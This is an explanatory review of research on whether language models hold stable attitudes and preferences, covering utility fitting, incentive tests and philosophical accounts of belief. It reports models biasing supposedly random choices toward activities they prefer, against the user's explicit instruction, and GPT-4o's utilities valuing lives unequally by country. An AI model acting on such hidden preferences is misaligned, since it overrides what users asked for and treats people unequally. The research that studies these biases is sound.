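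On a scale for being adaptable and engaged, models' self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. Both the self-ratings and the AI judges' ratings may reflect the same idea of a good assistant, so relying on AI judges could be misleading. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from only 25 models.

These scales measure chatbot behaviours such as wordiness, not attitudes, so the study is strong evidence against trusting consistent self-descriptions but weaker evidence about opinions on guns or taxes. It also covers only how models rank relative to one another. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) looked within individual models and also found that the link between self-ratings and behaviour in scenarios was inconsistent, and negative for several traits.

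### Coherent preferences

The best-known argument that models have values of their own doesn't use questionnaires written for people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ², so that:

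P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

The utility model divides the difference between two outcomes' average utilities by the square root of their summed variances. Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, converts the result into the probability that the language model chooses the first outcome. If the outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the language model should choose the first about 84% of the time. When one set of utilities predicts nearly all the choices, the preferences are coherent.

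Larger models' choices were more coherent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, compared with 25% for random choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". The Center for AI Safety now publishes models' rankings of people, companies and countries in Phan, Mazeika and colleagues' *AI Values Dashboard* (2026).

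Coherence alone is limited evidence of a stable attitude, because any consistent rule for ordering options avoids cycles. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) also had models rank names alphabetically, and the models did so almost perfectly. This does not show that the models value names that come earlier in the alphabet. Models might likewise choose between outcomes by how pleasant each description sounds.

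Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities guide other answers. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But these are still questions about preferences, in a different format.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a harder test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first confirmed that seven newer models had coherent preferences, because the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In the prompt, they told each model that if its piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

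| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging to do well or no urging | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The judges were AI models that didn't see the promises. The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, while the other rows show that writing quality could go up or down. The models' own rankings didn't motivate them in these tasks.

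That result is strong evidence against treating the rankings as goals, but weaker evidence against treating them as attitudes, since a translator can prefer one charity to another and translate equally well for both. Slama and colleagues' results fit this distinction. They measured how five models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations, then tested in separate conversations what else the ranking predicted. It correlated with the models' advice to users about where to donate at 0.94 to 0.98, but asking which recipient a model prefers is very close to asking which one it recommends, so this is less impressive than it seems. Refusals are a different kind of response, and models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). On reading questions with a donation at stake, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred,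 one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship. The ranking made no difference on complex agent tasks.

### Preferences in tasks that don't ask for them

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an unannounced test. Models scored 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a user asked the model to settle an argument among friends by picking one of two activities "completely at random". GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it had scored higher, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's score and how often the model chose it.

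When GPT-5.5 could look up the exact time to help it choose randomly, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often picked the rule for turning the time into a choice only after seeing the time. The correlation fell to 0.14 when GPT-5.5 had a coin-flip tool. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

This result answers several objections to questionnaires. The second task didn't involve giving an opinion, the first answers weren't in the conversation, and following the preference went against the instruction. A habit of agreeing or memorised survey text would not produce this result. Social desirability still might, since the low-scoring activities tended to be risky, expensive or controversial. Betley and colleagues also considered whether the scores reflect what is good for the user. They found that the model's own preferences usually explained the choices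 better, but the two were too closely related to be sure. If the cause is a general caution about risky activities, the model may still have an attitude, but towards risk rather than nightclubs.

A similar experiment on political opinions would be valuable. A researcher could measure a model's attitude to gun control, then ask it in a new conversation to pick one of two gun charities at random, or to estimate a number that one side of the debate would like to be high.

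### Reflection, functional belief and local claims

Santurkar and colleagues treat a model's opinions as reflections of the people behind its data and design. Mazeika and colleagues' own results give this some support, since larger models' preferences were more alike, which they attribute to overlapping training data. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues' *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) also gives it some support. In that study, GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories, and the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model could do this without special insight, just by absorbing common preferences. If 70% of people prefer one life, two random people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

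An attitude can be someone's own even if it came from others, as people get most of their political views from parents and neighbours. The reflection view explains why a model gives the answers it does, but the model may still have a disposition that affects what it does next.

Philosophers who define belief by its role in behaviour can accept both. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a related account from Robert Stalnaker, on which desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By that standard, GPT-5.5's supposedly random picks are some evidence of a desire about leisure activities, and Zhou and Ackerman's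 competition is evidence against a desire for the outcomes that models ranked highly, so the question has to be answered separately for each attitude.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), these terms adopt interpretationist definitions without claiming that they describe real belief. That is enough for survey researchers, who need only predictions. But Chalmers also argues that the thing we talk to is tied to one conversation and its memory. If so, a survey that starts a new conversation for each item questions a different short-lived quasi-agent each time, and consistent answers are more like a similarity among these quasi-agents than a stable attitude in one of them.

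*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses another objection, that a believer must be able to change its mind given strong counter-evidence. A model's stored parameters don't change during a conversation. A possible reply is that the model does respond to evidence in the prompt, so it could have beliefs that last as long as the conversation. Such beliefs would again not be the lasting disposition that the survey researcher hoped to find.

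Röttger and colleagues would limit claims to the prompt and setting tested. Experiments with economic games support that limit, because preferences found in one setting did not always hold in another. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models preferred equal splits of money, more strongly than people in similar experiments, but that hiding the social context shifted their choices. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' concern about inequality was close to zero, both when researchers measured preferences directly and when they inferred them from strategic games. Every model gave the environment a high weight when measured directly but a much lower one in the games.

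A claim about only one survey is safe but not very useful, because researchers survey a model to learn about more than its answers to that survey. They can extend the claim gradually, testing each new setting. Betley and colleagues' result supports a claim about GPT-5.5's scores and its choices between two leisure activities. It does not show whether the same scores would predict which trip the model books as a travel agent. Preferences failed to carry over into writing quality, which is a reason to test this prediction before assuming it holds.
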